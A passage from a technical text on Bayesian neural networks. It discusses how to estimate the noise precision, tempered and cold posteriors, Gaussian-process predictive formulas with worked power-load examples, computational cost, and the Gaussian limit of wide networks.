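MacKay also proved that for linear models with Gaussian noise, the evidence method's predictions are nearly exact when γ is large and the data are not grossly at odds with the model. He suggests that γ of about 3 is often enough. This answers the objection for a linear model's predictions, and a planner needs a prediction of the January load rather than the most probable weight vector. The proof is less conclusive for networks because it does not cover the error added by the quadratic approximation. Wolpert's point about the exact posterior remains valid, and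 MacKay agrees that the evidence method does not accurately approximate the full density over the weights.

### Validation data and a prior on β

Wolpert also had a practical objection. In MacKay's work on networks, the evidence at first did not track the test error, and MacKay then changed the prior until it did. Wolpert asked why someone who is going to consult held-out data anyway should not use them to set α and β directly.

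Evaluating β on held-out data requires the log density of the new readings, because squared error depends only on the predicted mean, which can stay the same even when the noise level is badly wrong. Assuming half the true noise variance lowers the log density by about 0.15 per reading on average, so over 100 held-out readings the joint density is higher under the true variance by a factor of roughly e¹⁵.

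The held-out errors also include the network's error at the new inputs, so their mean square estimates the noise variance plus the uncertainty about the function. If the mean square is 500 and the posterior variance of f* is 100, the noise variance is about 400. Using 500 for 1/β and then adding the posterior variance would count that uncertainty twice.

In the paper on the forecasting contest, MacKay listed four advantages of the evidence. It leaves all the data for training, it can be used to set the constants while the weights are still training, it does not have the sampling noise of a validation error, and its gradient can be used to set many constants at once. The last advantage mattered in the contest, where each input had its own α.

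One experiment in *Bayesian Interpolation* shows the sampling noise in test error. It used 37 training points and two test sets, each more than twice that size. The evidence estimate of α was 2.5, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0, and the values of α that minimised the two test errors were further apart than the ends of that range. Wolpert argued from the same plot that the experiment was an easy test for the evidence, because the test error hardly changed over three orders of magnitude around 2.5. Both readings are fair, since the minimum of a flat curve is hard to locate and locating it reduces the error very little.

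Estimating α from the evidence relies on the model being roughly right, which validation data can help check. MacKay acknowledges that with a poor prior this method will often give an α that leads to bad predictions, and he treats such a failure as a reason to look for a better prior. Neither the evidence nor validation data would have helped with the January forecasts, because held-out readings from the autumn could not have shown that the students would stay away.

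A third approach is to put a prior on β and average over it. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to βᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bβ). For fixed outputs, the posterior mean of β is then

(N + 2a)/(S + 2b)

so the prior acts like 2a earlier readings whose squared errors add up to 2b. Four imaginary readings with an average squared error of 0.5 change the precision in the running example from 4 to 24/7, or about 3.4. They also put a limit on β. If the network fits all 20 readings exactly, the mean of β is 12 and no longer infinite. That limit comes entirely from the prior, so the modeller needs some real knowledge of the noise, such as the meter's specification.

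The usual uninformative prior is flat on the weights and proportional to 1/σ² on the noise variance σ². In a linear model with d weights, the posterior for σ² is then an inverse-gamma distribution, which Le (2026) writes out in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* The posterior mean of β is (N − d)/S. This matches the evidence estimate, because under a flat prior the data alone determine every weight and γ equals d. The posterior mean of σ² is slightly larger than S/(N − d), because the distribution has a long tail towards high noise.

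| Estimate for N = 20 and S = 5 | Noise variance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | S/N | 0.25 |
| Gamma prior worth 4 readings, outputs fixed | (S + 2b)/(N + 2a) | 0.29 |
| Evidence with γ = 4 | S/(N − γ) | 0.3125 |
| Mean under the 1/σ² prior with 4 weights | S/(N − d − 2) | 0.36 |
| Least squares with 12 weights | S/(N − k) | 0.625 |

### Tempered and cold posteriors

Some methods change the weight of the data on purpose. Tempering raises the likelihood to the power 1/T and leaves the prior alone. A cold posterior raises both to the power 1/T, with T below 1. (This T is separate from the physicists' reading of 1/β as a temperature.)

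For Gaussian noise, raising the density to the power 1/T multiplies the exponent −(β/2)(y − f)² by 1/T, so β becomes β/T in the posterior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a new Gaussian likelihood with a different noise variance. The paper gives the new variance as σ²/λ², where λ = 1/T is the power, but multiplying the exponent by λ gives σ²/λ.

In the linear model the ordinary posterior is Gaussian with

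mean (XᵀX + (α/β) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance (αI + βXᵀX)⁻¹

Replacing β by β/T gives the tempered posterior:

mean (XᵀX + (Tα/β) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance (αI + (β/T) XᵀX)⁻¹

Changing T moves the mean because T multiplies the strength of the weight decay. The mean moves towards the least-squares fit when T is below 1 and towards the prior when T is above 1. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) plots this shift for a straight line, although its printed formula for the tempered mean has a stray factor of 1/T in front of XᵀX.

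The cold posterior divides both α and β by T. Their ratio stays the same, so the mean does too. The covariance becomes T(αI + βXᵀX)⁻¹, which is the ordinary covariance multiplied by T. An appendix to *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves the same result. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) notes that, with Gaussian priors, a cold posterior is a tempered one whose prior variance has also been multiplied by T.

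The four readings from earlier show the difference. Let the noise standard deviation be 100 and T be ¼.

| Posterior | Mean forecast | S.d. of f* | S.d. of y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 548 | 45 | 110 |
| Tempered | 556 | 24 | 103 |
| Cold | 548 | 22 | 102 |

The last column uses the original noise variance of 100² for the new measurement, as is usual. Tempering with Gaussian noise therefore separates the two roles of β. It uses one noise level for fitting and another for prediction, so the tempered row is the mixed case from the first table.

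If the model is right and the calculation exact, T = 1 is the correct choice. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) therefore calls it surprising that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a cold posterior, meaning T below 1. One explanation is that the assumed noise is too large. Kapoor and colleagues make this case for image classification, where the usual likelihood has no parameter like β and the labels contain hardly any errors. They also report earlier work by Adlam and colleagues in which a cold posterior helped in regression with exact inference because the assumed noise level was wrong. In regression, correcting β is a more direct remedy. Simulations with a known noise level can test how much a wrong β matters. Changing T can also compensate for an approximate posterior that is too wide or too narrow.

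### Choosing the temperature from data

Three recent theoretical papers study whether T can be chosen from data. All three temper only the likelihood, raising it to the power 1/T, which they write as η, τ or α. They focus mainly on T above 1, which gives the data less weight to protect against a wrong model.

Le studied a selection rule that Zafar and Nicholls proposed in 2024. For each candidate T, one draws weights from the tempered posterior, simulates new targets with the untempered noise, and computes the log-likelihood of the simulated targets under the drawn weights. The p-value is the probability that this log-likelihood is lower than the log-likelihood of the real targets at the posterior mean. A small p-value indicates that the model fits badly. The rule picks the largest T whose p-value is at least 0.10.

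Le proved that in a Gaussian linear model with known noise variance and a flat prior on the weights, the p-value is

P(χ²_N > βS)

where χ²_N is the sum of N squared standard Gaussian values. T does not appear. With a flat prior there is nothing to pull the posterior mean away from the least-squares fit, so the real targets have the same log-likelihood at every T. The simulated targets differ from their own weights' outputs only by fresh noise, so their log-likelihood has the same distribution at every T as well. For N = 20 and S = 5, the p-value is 0.46 at every T if β is 4, and 0.005 at every T if β is 8. The check can expose a wrong noise level, but it has no information about tempering.

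When the noise variance is unknown and has the 1/σ² prior, the p-value depends on N, d and T but no longer on the data. The rule's choice of T is therefore fixed before any data are collected, and it is usually the largest candidate. In simulations with 80 readings and three weights, the rule chose T = 10. The resulting 90% intervals contained 97% to 99% of new targets and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from T = 1 or from held-out selection. The result does not hold exactly under an informative prior, because the posterior mean then changes with T. Le adds that this change reflects conflict between the prior and the data, so it does not make the check a reliable guide to T.

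Held-out prediction is the obvious alternative, and here McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, found a different obstacle. With enough data, all values of T between two fixed positive limits give nearly the same predictions. The simplest case is N readings of a constant with noise variance σ² and a flat prior. The tempered posterior for the constant has variance Tσ²/N, so a new reading has the predictive variance

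σ²(1 + T/N)

With 100 readings, going from T = ¼ to T = 4 raises the predicted standard deviation from 1.001σ to 1.020σ. With four readings, the same change raises it from 1.03σ to 1.41σ. Small samples are therefore an exception, and McLatchie and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no data where T still matters at 100 observations.

Their theorem holds even if the model is wrong, provided that the predicted density changes smoothly with the parameters and the posterior concentrates around a single best value as the data grow. It applies only to predictions of new measurements, not to the uncertainty in the function itself. In the example, the standard deviation of f* is σ√(T/N), which is four times as large at T = 4 as at T = ¼ however many readings there are, so someone who wants error bars on the function still has to choose T.

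McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot fix the calibration of a wrong model in large samples. They mention Wu and Martin's proposal to temper the predicted density as well. For Gaussian noise, once the density is rescaled to integrate to one, the variance is then T/β in both fitting and prediction, which is the same as replacing β with β/T.

If the predictions hardly depend on T, a search for the best T may return almost any value. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, tested this by simulating linear regressions with up to 5,000 readings. With a correct model, cross-validation on the log density selected effectively T = 0 about half the time, which reduces the posterior to the maximum-likelihood estimate. The rest of the time, it selected a T that grew with N.

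With a wrong model, the chosen T grew about as fast as N, probably because the model's noise variance was too low. Ray and colleagues had left out an input that contributed a variance of 1, so the errors had a variance of 2, but the model's noise variance stayed at 1. By the formula above, if σ² is fixed, the predictions widen only when T is comparable to N. Choosing T by cross-validation seems to have compensated, through the first role of β, for an error in the second. Estimating β would have dealt with that error directly.

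Ray and colleagues prove that if T grows more slowly than N, the tempered posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a variance proportional to T/N. For the posterior mean to agree with that estimate to within sampling error, T must grow more slowly than √N. In their regression example, the prior shifts the mean by order T/N and the sampling error is of order 1/√N, so the shift is negligible only if T is much smaller than √N. With 2,500 readings, T must be well below 50. These results assume a fixed number of parameters, a smooth likelihood with a unique maximum, and a selected T that settles into a predictable rate of growth. A separate theorem covers the case where T is sometimes effectively zero.

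These results are consistent if we treat a tempered posterior as having about N/T readings. McLatchie and colleagues keep T within fixed limits, so N/T grows with the data and the predictions converge. Ray and colleagues let T grow, and the Gaussian limit fails when N/T stops growing. In Le's simulations, 80 readings at T = 10 count as only eight for estimating three weights and a variance. Intervals that are too wide are therefore unsurprising and do not contradict the large-sample theorem.

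None of the three covers the networks in which T below 1 has improved predictions. Swapping two hidden units in one of MacKay's networks, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the posterior has several equally high peaks and cannot concentrate on one weight vector. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, but still suggest that the cold posterior effect is an example of what they found. That seems premature, because their theorem makes the choice of T unimportant, while the cold posterior effect is that a lower T predicts better.

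## Predicting at a new input by integrating over the training outputs

The posterior predictive distribution averages a network's predictions over all settings of its weights. We can calculate the same distribution by integrating instead over the network's possible outputs at the N training inputs. A network may have millions of weights, but the targets depend on them only through these N outputs. If the prior over the outputs is Gaussian, the integral has a closed form that requires only matrix algebra.

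### From the joint prior to the prediction

Suppose we draw the weights at random from the prior and compute the network's outputs, f at the N training inputs and f* at one new input x*. These N + 1 numbers have a joint distribution, the prior p(f*, f). It describes which outputs tend to be high or low together, and it does not depend on the training targets.

The targets enter through the Gaussian likelihood p(y | f). Multiplying it by the joint prior gives

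p(f*, f, y) = p(y | f) p(f*, f)

This step relies on the targets differing from f only by noise, so that anyone who knew f would learn nothing more about y from f*. We know y but not f. Integrating over f leaves p(f*, y), and dividing by the evidence p(y) conditions on the targets:

p(f* | y) = (1/p(y)) ∫ p(y | f) p(f*, f) df

The evidence is the same integral without f*, p(y) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f) df. Bassetti and colleagues call it the partition function, the term used in statistical physics.

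There is a second way to write the result. The joint prior factors as p(f* | f) p(f), and by Bayes' rule p(y | f) p(f)/p(y) is the posterior p(f | y). So

p(f* | y) = ∫ p(f* | f) p(f | y) df

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) gives both forms. In the second, the targets affect only p(f | y), which describes the network's outputs at the training inputs. The other factor, p(f* | f), comes from the prior alone. Readings from the autumn can therefore correct a bad prior at the hours they cover, but extrapolating from those hours to an hour in January depends on the prior.

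Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) carried out the recipe literally in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. They drew networks from the prior and kept each one with probability exp(−(β/2)S), where S is its sum of squared errors. The outputs of the kept networks at x* are exact draws from p(f* | y), whatever the size of the network. With β = 100 and a small data set, they kept 3,187 of two million networks when each hidden layer had one unit, and 8,596 when each had 1,000. The method is hopeless for MacKay's building, because noise in the readings makes βS about 2,926 even for the true function. A network that matched that function perfectly would be kept with a probability of about e^−1463.

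### Why the integral over weights agrees

The usual formula averages over the posterior of the weights:

p(f* | y) = (1/p(y)) ∫ p(f* | w) p(y | w) p(w) dw

With Gaussian noise, the likelihood p(y | w) depends on the weights only through the training outputs f, so Hron and colleagues call f a sufficient statistic. All weight settings that produce the same f have the same likelihood, so we can group the settings by f and take p(y | f) outside the integral within each group. The remaining integral gives the prior density of the weights that produce both f and f*, which is p(f*, f) by definition. We then add up the groups by integrating over f, which gives the formula of the previous section.

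To compare the two calculations, suppose three settings of the weights have equal prior probability. Settings A and B both give 500 kilowatts at the one training hour, but at the new hour A gives 520 and B gives 560. Setting C gives 540 at the training hour and 600 at the new one. The meter shows 510 at the training hour, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20.

- Over weights: the posterior probabilities of A, B and C are 42.2%, 42.2% and 15.5%, and the average prediction is 549 kilowatts.
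- Over training outputs: the training output is 500 with probability 84.5%, and the new output then averages 540. It is 540 with probability 15.5%, and the new output is then 600. The average is again 549.

More readings at the training hour would reduce the probability of C, but they could never separate A from B.

The argument holds for any network and any prior over the weights, provided the likelihood depends on the weights only through f. If the network also outputs a noise variance for each input, f must include those variances. The argument would fail for a loss that penalised the slope of the network at the training inputs, because the values in f do not determine the slope.

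The agreement also holds only for averages. Wolpert objected that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) sharpen this objection in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, pointing out that reparameterizing a model can make any setting of the weights the most probable one. Searching for the most probable function instead reduced overfitting in their small regression problem, but with neural networks the search has trivial solutions of infinite density, and the function it finds need not be closer to the posterior average.

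### The Gaussian closed form

We now assume that the joint prior is Gaussian with mean zero. This is true for outputs that are linear in Gaussian weights, and approximately true for very wide networks. If it is true for every finite set of inputs, the prior is a Gaussian process. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. K is the N × N matrix of covariances among the training outputs, and k* is the vector of N covariances between the training outputs and f*.

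Both factors in the integral follow from the conditioning rule for Gaussian quantities. Given f, the latent output f* has

mean k*ᵀK⁻¹f

variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*

The targets have covariance K + I/β, because independent noise adds 1/β to each variance and leaves the covariances alone. Given y, the training outputs therefore have

mean K(K + I/β)⁻¹y

covariance K − K(K + I/β)⁻¹K

Lu (2023), in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks*, combines the same two pieces. Given f, we can write f* as k*ᵀK⁻¹f plus an independent remainder. To get the mean of f*, replace f by its posterior mean, and K⁻¹K cancels. To get the variance, add the variance of the remainder to the variance that f* inherits from f:

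[k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*] + [k*ᵀK⁻¹k* − k*ᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹k*]

The two middle terms cancel too. Given the targets, f* is Gaussian with

mean k*ᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹y

variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹k*

A new measurement y* has the same mean, and its variance is larger by 1/β.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give a shorter derivation in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. Since f* and y are jointly Gaussian, with covariance k*, applying the conditioning rule once gives the result. Similarly, Lindner, Dahmen and colleagues (2023), in *A theory of data variability in Neural Network Bayesian inference*, write the predictive distribution as p(y*, y)/p(y), the density of N + 1 targets divided by the density of N. The longer derivation is still useful because it separates the two sources of uncertainty about f*.

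The short route never inverts K on its own, which matters when the network has fewer weights than there are readings. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, with a prior variance of 1 for w and β = 4, and the readings are 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. To predict at x* = 3 using the weight, we first find that the posterior for w has precision 1 + 4(1 + 4) = 21 and mean 4(2 + 6)/21 = 1.524, so f* has mean 4.571 and variance 9/21 = 0.429. If we work with the outputs instead, K has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), k* is (3, 6) and k(x*, x*) is 9, and the formulas give the same mean and variance. K has no inverse here because the output at x = 2 is always twice the output at x = 1, but adding I/β makes the matrix invertible.

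In *A brief note on understanding neural networks as Gaussian processes*, Guo (2021) handles a nonzero prior mean by subtracting it from the targets, applying the formula, and adding the prior mean at x* back. Guo also shows that the resulting prediction minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the function. In a linear model, this is least squares with weight decay.

### Two readings and one forecast

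In this example, the building has a prior mean of 500 kilowatts, and all values are deviations from that mean in units of 100 kilowatts. The two training outputs and f* each have a prior variance of 1. The training outputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and their covariances with f* are k* = (0.8, 0.5). The readings are y = (2, 1), or 700 and 600 kilowatts. With β = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 50 kilowatts.

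The matrix K + I/β has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its determinant is 1.5625 − 0.25 = 1.3125, so its inverse has 1.25/1.3125 = 0.952 on the diagonal and −0.381 off it. Multiplying by k* gives the weight of each reading in the forecast:

k*ᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹ = (0.571, 0.171)

The mean is 0.571 × 2 + 0.171 × 1 = 1.314. The latent variance is 1 − (0.571 × 0.8 + 0.171 × 0.5) = 0.457, and the variance of a new measurement is 0.457 + 0.25 = 0.707. In the original units, the forecast is 631 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 68 for the latent output and 84 for the meter reading.

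The measurement variance has three parts. If we knew both training outputs exactly, f* would still have a variance of 0.347, because the function can vary between inputs. Noise in the two readings leaves the training outputs uncertain and adds 0.110. Noise in the new measurement adds the remaining 0.25.

| β | Noise s.d. | Mean | Variance of f* | Variance of y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 1.600 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
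| 100 | 0.1 | 1.586 | 0.352 | 0.362 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.314 | 0.457 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.632 | 1.632 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.991 | 101.0 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | 0 | 1 | no limit |

The readings are exact when β is infinite. As β approaches zero, they contain almost no information, and the mean and variance of f* approach their prior values. The variance of y* grows without bound, because the new measurement would be as noisy as the old ones.

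Two readings are far too few to choose between these rows. The evidence also has a closed form here:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + I/β) − (N/2) log 2π

It gives the targets a density of 0.0249 at infinite β, 0.0275 at β = 4 and 0.0283 at β = 1. The densities differ by less than 15%, while the forecast falls from 660 kilowatts to 588.

Whether to use the spread of f* or of y* depends on the decision. Suppose the building must reserve power in advance, and each kilowatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a kilowatt of spare capacity. The reservation with the lowest expected cost is the level that demand exceeds 10% of the time. For the meter reading y*, this level is 739 kilowatts. Using the standard deviation of f* instead would give 718 kilowatts, and the building would run short about 15% of the time.

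### Targets do not change the variance

With the kernel and β fixed, the variance does not depend on the targets. The latent variance would still be 0.457 if the readings were 20 and −10, even though a reading of 20 is about 18 standard deviations from its prior mean.

Lu calls this a shortcoming of the Gaussian case and shows that it disappears in networks of finite width. Lu's example is a network with one hidden layer of cosine units and two inputs whose outputs have a prior correlation c. The output at one input is known exactly and equals z, in units of its prior standard deviation. With infinitely many hidden units, the other output has variance 1 − c² for any z. With n hidden units, and keeping only the leading correction to the prior, the variance is

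(1 − c²) · [1 + 4(2 − c²)(z² − 1) / (16n + z⁴ − 6z² + 3)]

For c = 0.5 and 25 hidden units, this gives 0.74 when z is 0, 0.79 when z is 2, and 0.85 when z is 3, compared with 0.75 at infinite width. A large output is evidence that this network has large output weights, so its other outputs are more uncertain. The effect is modest at 25 units and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. MacKay's networks had only four to eight units, of a different kind, so the Gaussian formula should be less accurate for them.

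### Far from the data

If the covariances in k* are all close to zero, the readings have almost no weight, so the mean approaches the prior mean and the latent variance approaches k(x*, x*). How quickly this happens depends on the kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential, exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. With ℓ = 1, β = 4 and a single reading of 2, the forecast changes with distance as follows.

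| Distance from the reading | Mean | Variance of f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Predictions far from the training data don't always return to the prior. In the one-weight model above, the covariance between outputs grows with x, so the forecast continues along the fitted line and its standard deviation rises in proportion to x. In a tanh network, the hidden units level off at extreme inputs, so the outputs there stay correlated with the outputs at ordinary inputs. For a January colder than anything in the training data, these three priors would give different forecasts and error bars, even though all three might fit the autumn readings.

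The length-scale also affects how much of the variation in the readings we attribute to noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed a wrong length-scale and chose the other two constants by maximising the evidence. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because the function could bend sharply enough to pass through nearly every point. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, because the function could not follow the bends in the data and the model treated them as noise. In terms of β, the estimates are about 400 million and 1.3, and the true value is 100. The evidence was clearly higher for the correct length-scale than for either alternative. So an estimate of β from the evidence can be badly wrong if the kernel is wrong, and comparing kernels by their evidence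 can help in choosing a better one.

### Repeated measurements

Two new measurements under identical conditions share one latent output but have separate noise. In the example, each has variance 0.707 and their covariance is 0.457, so their correlation is 0.65. Before anyone takes them, the average of m such measurements has variance

0.457 + 0.25/m

For 100 measurements, the variance of the average is 0.460, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 68 kilowatts. Averaging removes nearly all the noise but does not reduce the uncertainty about the function. A planner who treated the 100 forecast errors as independent would divide the single-measurement variance of 0.707 by 100 and get a standard deviation of 8 kilowatts, which is too small by a factor of eight.

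Once taken, the measurements become training data and reduce the uncertainty about f*. The latent variance falls to 0.16 after one measurement at x* and to about 0.0025 after 100.

Repeating the readings at the two original inputs helps much less. A hundred readings at each input are equivalent to one reading there with a noise variance of 0.0025, which gives a latent variance of 0.348 at x*. More repeats cannot bring it below 0.347, the value for exact readings, so reducing it further requires readings at other inputs.

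### Predicting at several inputs together

The derivation doesn't change if f* is a vector of latent outputs at M new inputs. Let A be the M × M matrix of prior covariances among them, and C the M × N matrix of their covariances with the training outputs. Given y, they are jointly Gaussian with

mean C(K + I/β)⁻¹y

covariance A − C(K + I/β)⁻¹Cᵀ

For new measurements, we add 1/β only to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, because the noise is independent between measurements. The diagonal contains the variances we already have. The other entries are the covariances between forecast errors at different inputs, which we need to calculate the variance of a forecast total or difference.

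The example can be extended to a second new hour, whose latent output has covariances of 0.5 and 0.8 with the training outputs and a prior covariance of 0.7 with f*. The forecast for this hour is 591 kilowatts, with the same latent variance of 0.457, and the posterior covariance between the two latent outputs is 0.277. The forecast for total metered use over both hours is 1,223 kilowatt-hours, with a standard deviation of 140. Ignoring the covariance would reduce the standard deviation to 119. This discrepancy grows with the number of hours. If every pair among 24 hours had this covariance, the standard deviation of the daily total would be about 1,300 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 410 for independent errors.

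Covariances can be negative after training, even if the kernel is positive everywhere. Rasmussen and Williams explain that a smooth function that is below its expected value on one side of a reading tends to be above it on the other. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1, an exact reading midway between two inputs that are 2 apart changes the correlation between the function values at those inputs from 0.14 to −0.37. The errors at the two inputs then partly cancel when the predictions are added.

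The covariances also help us choose what to measure next. A measurement with variance B and covariance c with f* reduces the variance of f* by c²/B. We can calculate this reduction beforehand because it does not depend on the targets. Suppose nobody can take a reading at x*, where the current variance is 0.457.

| Next reading | Variance of f* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Second training input again | 0.453 |
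| First training input again | 0.411 |
| The other new hour | 0.349 |

*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) uses this kind of selection to test Bayesian models. MacKay had pointed out that the simpler rule of measuring wherever the variance is highest tends to pick points at the edge of the input space. These points may have little relevance to the predictions that matter.

For most networks the covariance matrix has no closed form, but one can estimate it by drawing functions from an approximate posterior and averaging the products of their deviations from their mean at each pair of inputs. Wang and colleagues found that models differ significantly in how accurately they estimate the correlations between outputs at different inputs. They also found that the joint log-likelihood of several targets is a poor test of this accuracy, because it depends too heavily on the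 variances at single inputs. They therefore give every model the same means and variances before comparing the joint likelihoods.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated data from random neural networks and found that some popular Bayesian methods predicted accurately at one input at a time but poorly when predicting jointly at many inputs. The quality of the joint predictions determined how well the methods did in later decision tasks. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the comparison to real data. After tuning, all the methods performed about equally at single inputs, but their joint predictions still differed clearly. A benchmark that scores one target at a time would miss the error in the daily total above.

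### The cost of an exact answer

Solving a system of N linear equations with the matrix K + I/β takes the most computation. The standard method, given by Rasmussen and Williams, is the Cholesky decomposition, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. It takes about N³/6 operations. Each new input then takes only about N²/2 more operations for the variance, and fewer for the mean. The decomposition also gives the determinant in the evidence with almost no extra computation.

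For the 2,926 readings from the building, N³/6 is about four billion operations, which a modern laptop completes in about a second. Ten times as many readings would take a thousand times as much work and a hundred times as much memory. At a million readings, the matrix alone would fill eight terabytes. In 2006, Rasmussen and Williams judged that 44,484 readings from a robot arm were too many for the exact method, so they used an approximation based on 4,096 of them. Its mean squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the test targets, compared with 7.5% for linear regression.

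For a model that is linear in its weights, one can avoid the N³ computation by working with the weights. The matrix to invert then has one row per weight, so this form takes less computation when there are fewer weights than readings. A very wide network has more weights than readings, so the function-space form is the practical one.

Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, put the limit for direct methods at around 10,000 readings. Larger problems need iterative solvers, which start from a guess and improve it step by step. Their solver updates one block of unknowns at a time and spreads the work over several graphics processors. They ran it on taxi data with 331 million readings.

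Joint predictions have a cubic cost of their own. Drawing a random function at M new inputs from the covariance matrix takes on the order of M³ operations. Rathore and colleagues use a cheaper method from earlier work, called pathwise conditioning. It draws a function from the prior, adds simulated noise at the training inputs, and corrects the function by the amount it misses the real readings:

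corrected f* = f* + C(K + I/β)⁻¹(y − f − ε)

Suppose a prior draw in the two-reading example gives f = (0.5, −0.2) and f* = 0.3, with simulated noise of (0.1, 0.3). The draw plus noise falls below the readings by (1.4, 0.9). Applying the weights 0.571 and 0.171 to these differences raises f* by 0.954, to 1.254. Repeating this with new draws gives values with mean 1.314 and variance 0.457. Each draw requires one more linear solve but no M × M decomposition. The resulting distribution is exact only if the prior draws are exact, and in practice the method approximates them with a finite set of random features.

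Another way to reduce the computation is to change the kernel. *gp2Scale* (2025) uses kernels that are exactly zero for many pairs of inputs, so most entries of K are zero and the computer can skip them. This allows calculations that are exact for the chosen kernel with 10 million readings, although they need more computing power than some approximate methods. A zero covariance makes two outputs independent under the prior, so if the output at x* has zero covariance with every training output, the forecast there is the prior.

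## Exact predictive distributions for infinitely wide and linear networks

The closed-form prediction requires the network's outputs to be jointly Gaussian under the prior. In ordinary networks they are not, but the predictive distribution is still known exactly in two cases. As a network gets wider, its prior approaches a Gaussian process, and the closed form applies in the limit. In a network without nonlinearities, the predictive distribution at any width is a mixture of Gaussians whose spread depends on the targets.

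### Why wide networks have a Gaussian prior

Consider a network with one layer of n hidden units and no constant at the output:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x)

Under the prior, each hidden unit draws its own weights independently, so the n terms vⱼhⱼ(x) are independent and have the same distribution. Let the output weights vⱼ have mean zero and variance 1/n. The sum then has variance E[h(x)²] at any width, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when n is large. In 1996 the statistician Radford Neal applied this argument to several inputs at once. The outputs at N + 1 inputs form a vector that is also a sum of n independent terms, so they become jointly Gaussian, with the kernel

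k(x, x′) = E[h(x) h(x′)]

If the output weights kept a fixed variance instead, the variance of the output would grow in proportion to n.

This average has no closed form for tanh units, but it has one for erf, a similar S-shaped function. If the weighted sums entering a hidden unit at two inputs each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, then the kernel between the inputs is (2/π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.22. The variance at each input is (2/π) arcsin(2/3) = 0.46, so the network's outputs at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.47.

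Hron and colleagues list later proofs that extend the limit to deep networks and to networks with convolutional or attention layers. How quickly networks approach the limit is less settled, according to *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026). Some bounds cover the outputs at a fixed set of inputs, and others cover the whole random function.

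There is another way to see the limit, which also explains what happens at finite width. Fix the weights inside the network and let only the output weights vary. The output is now a weighted sum of fixed quantities with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with the kernel

(1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)

This kernel is random because it depends on the inner weights. A finite network's prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, one for each kernel that the inner weights can produce. As n grows, the average over hidden units converges to its expected value, and the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) also uses the randomness of the kernel, for networks of any depth.

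Independence between the weights is essential here. If all the output weights share one random scale, adding hidden units does not average out that scale. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) shows that, for a class of priors with dependent weights, the posterior at infinite width is still a Gaussian mixture.

### The posterior of a wide network

A Gaussian limit for the prior does not automatically give one for the posterior. Hron and colleagues proved that the exact posterior converges too. The reason is short. For any bounded continuous function g of the outputs,

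posterior average of g = E[g(f*, f) p(y | f)] / E[p(y | f)]

where both averages on the right are over the prior. The Gaussian likelihood is itself bounded and continuous in f, so both averages converge when the prior does. Their ratio then converges as well, provided the limiting evidence is not zero.

The theorem keeps the readings and β fixed as the width grows. It does not by itself show that the predictive mean and variance converge, because f* and its square are unbounded. For example, a quantity that equals n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise converges to zero in distribution as n grows, but its mean is always 1. Hron and colleagues therefore also require the corresponding averages to converge under the prior. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) bounds the remaining distance between the two posteriors and extends the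 result to the network's derivatives.

Hron and colleagues tested this theorem in the rejection-sampling experiment described earlier, using networks with three hidden layers of erf units and widths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They compared the posterior mean and covariance at 100 evenly spaced inputs with the closed form. The differences shrank as the width grew, and at the largest width the two predictions were indistinguishable in their plot.

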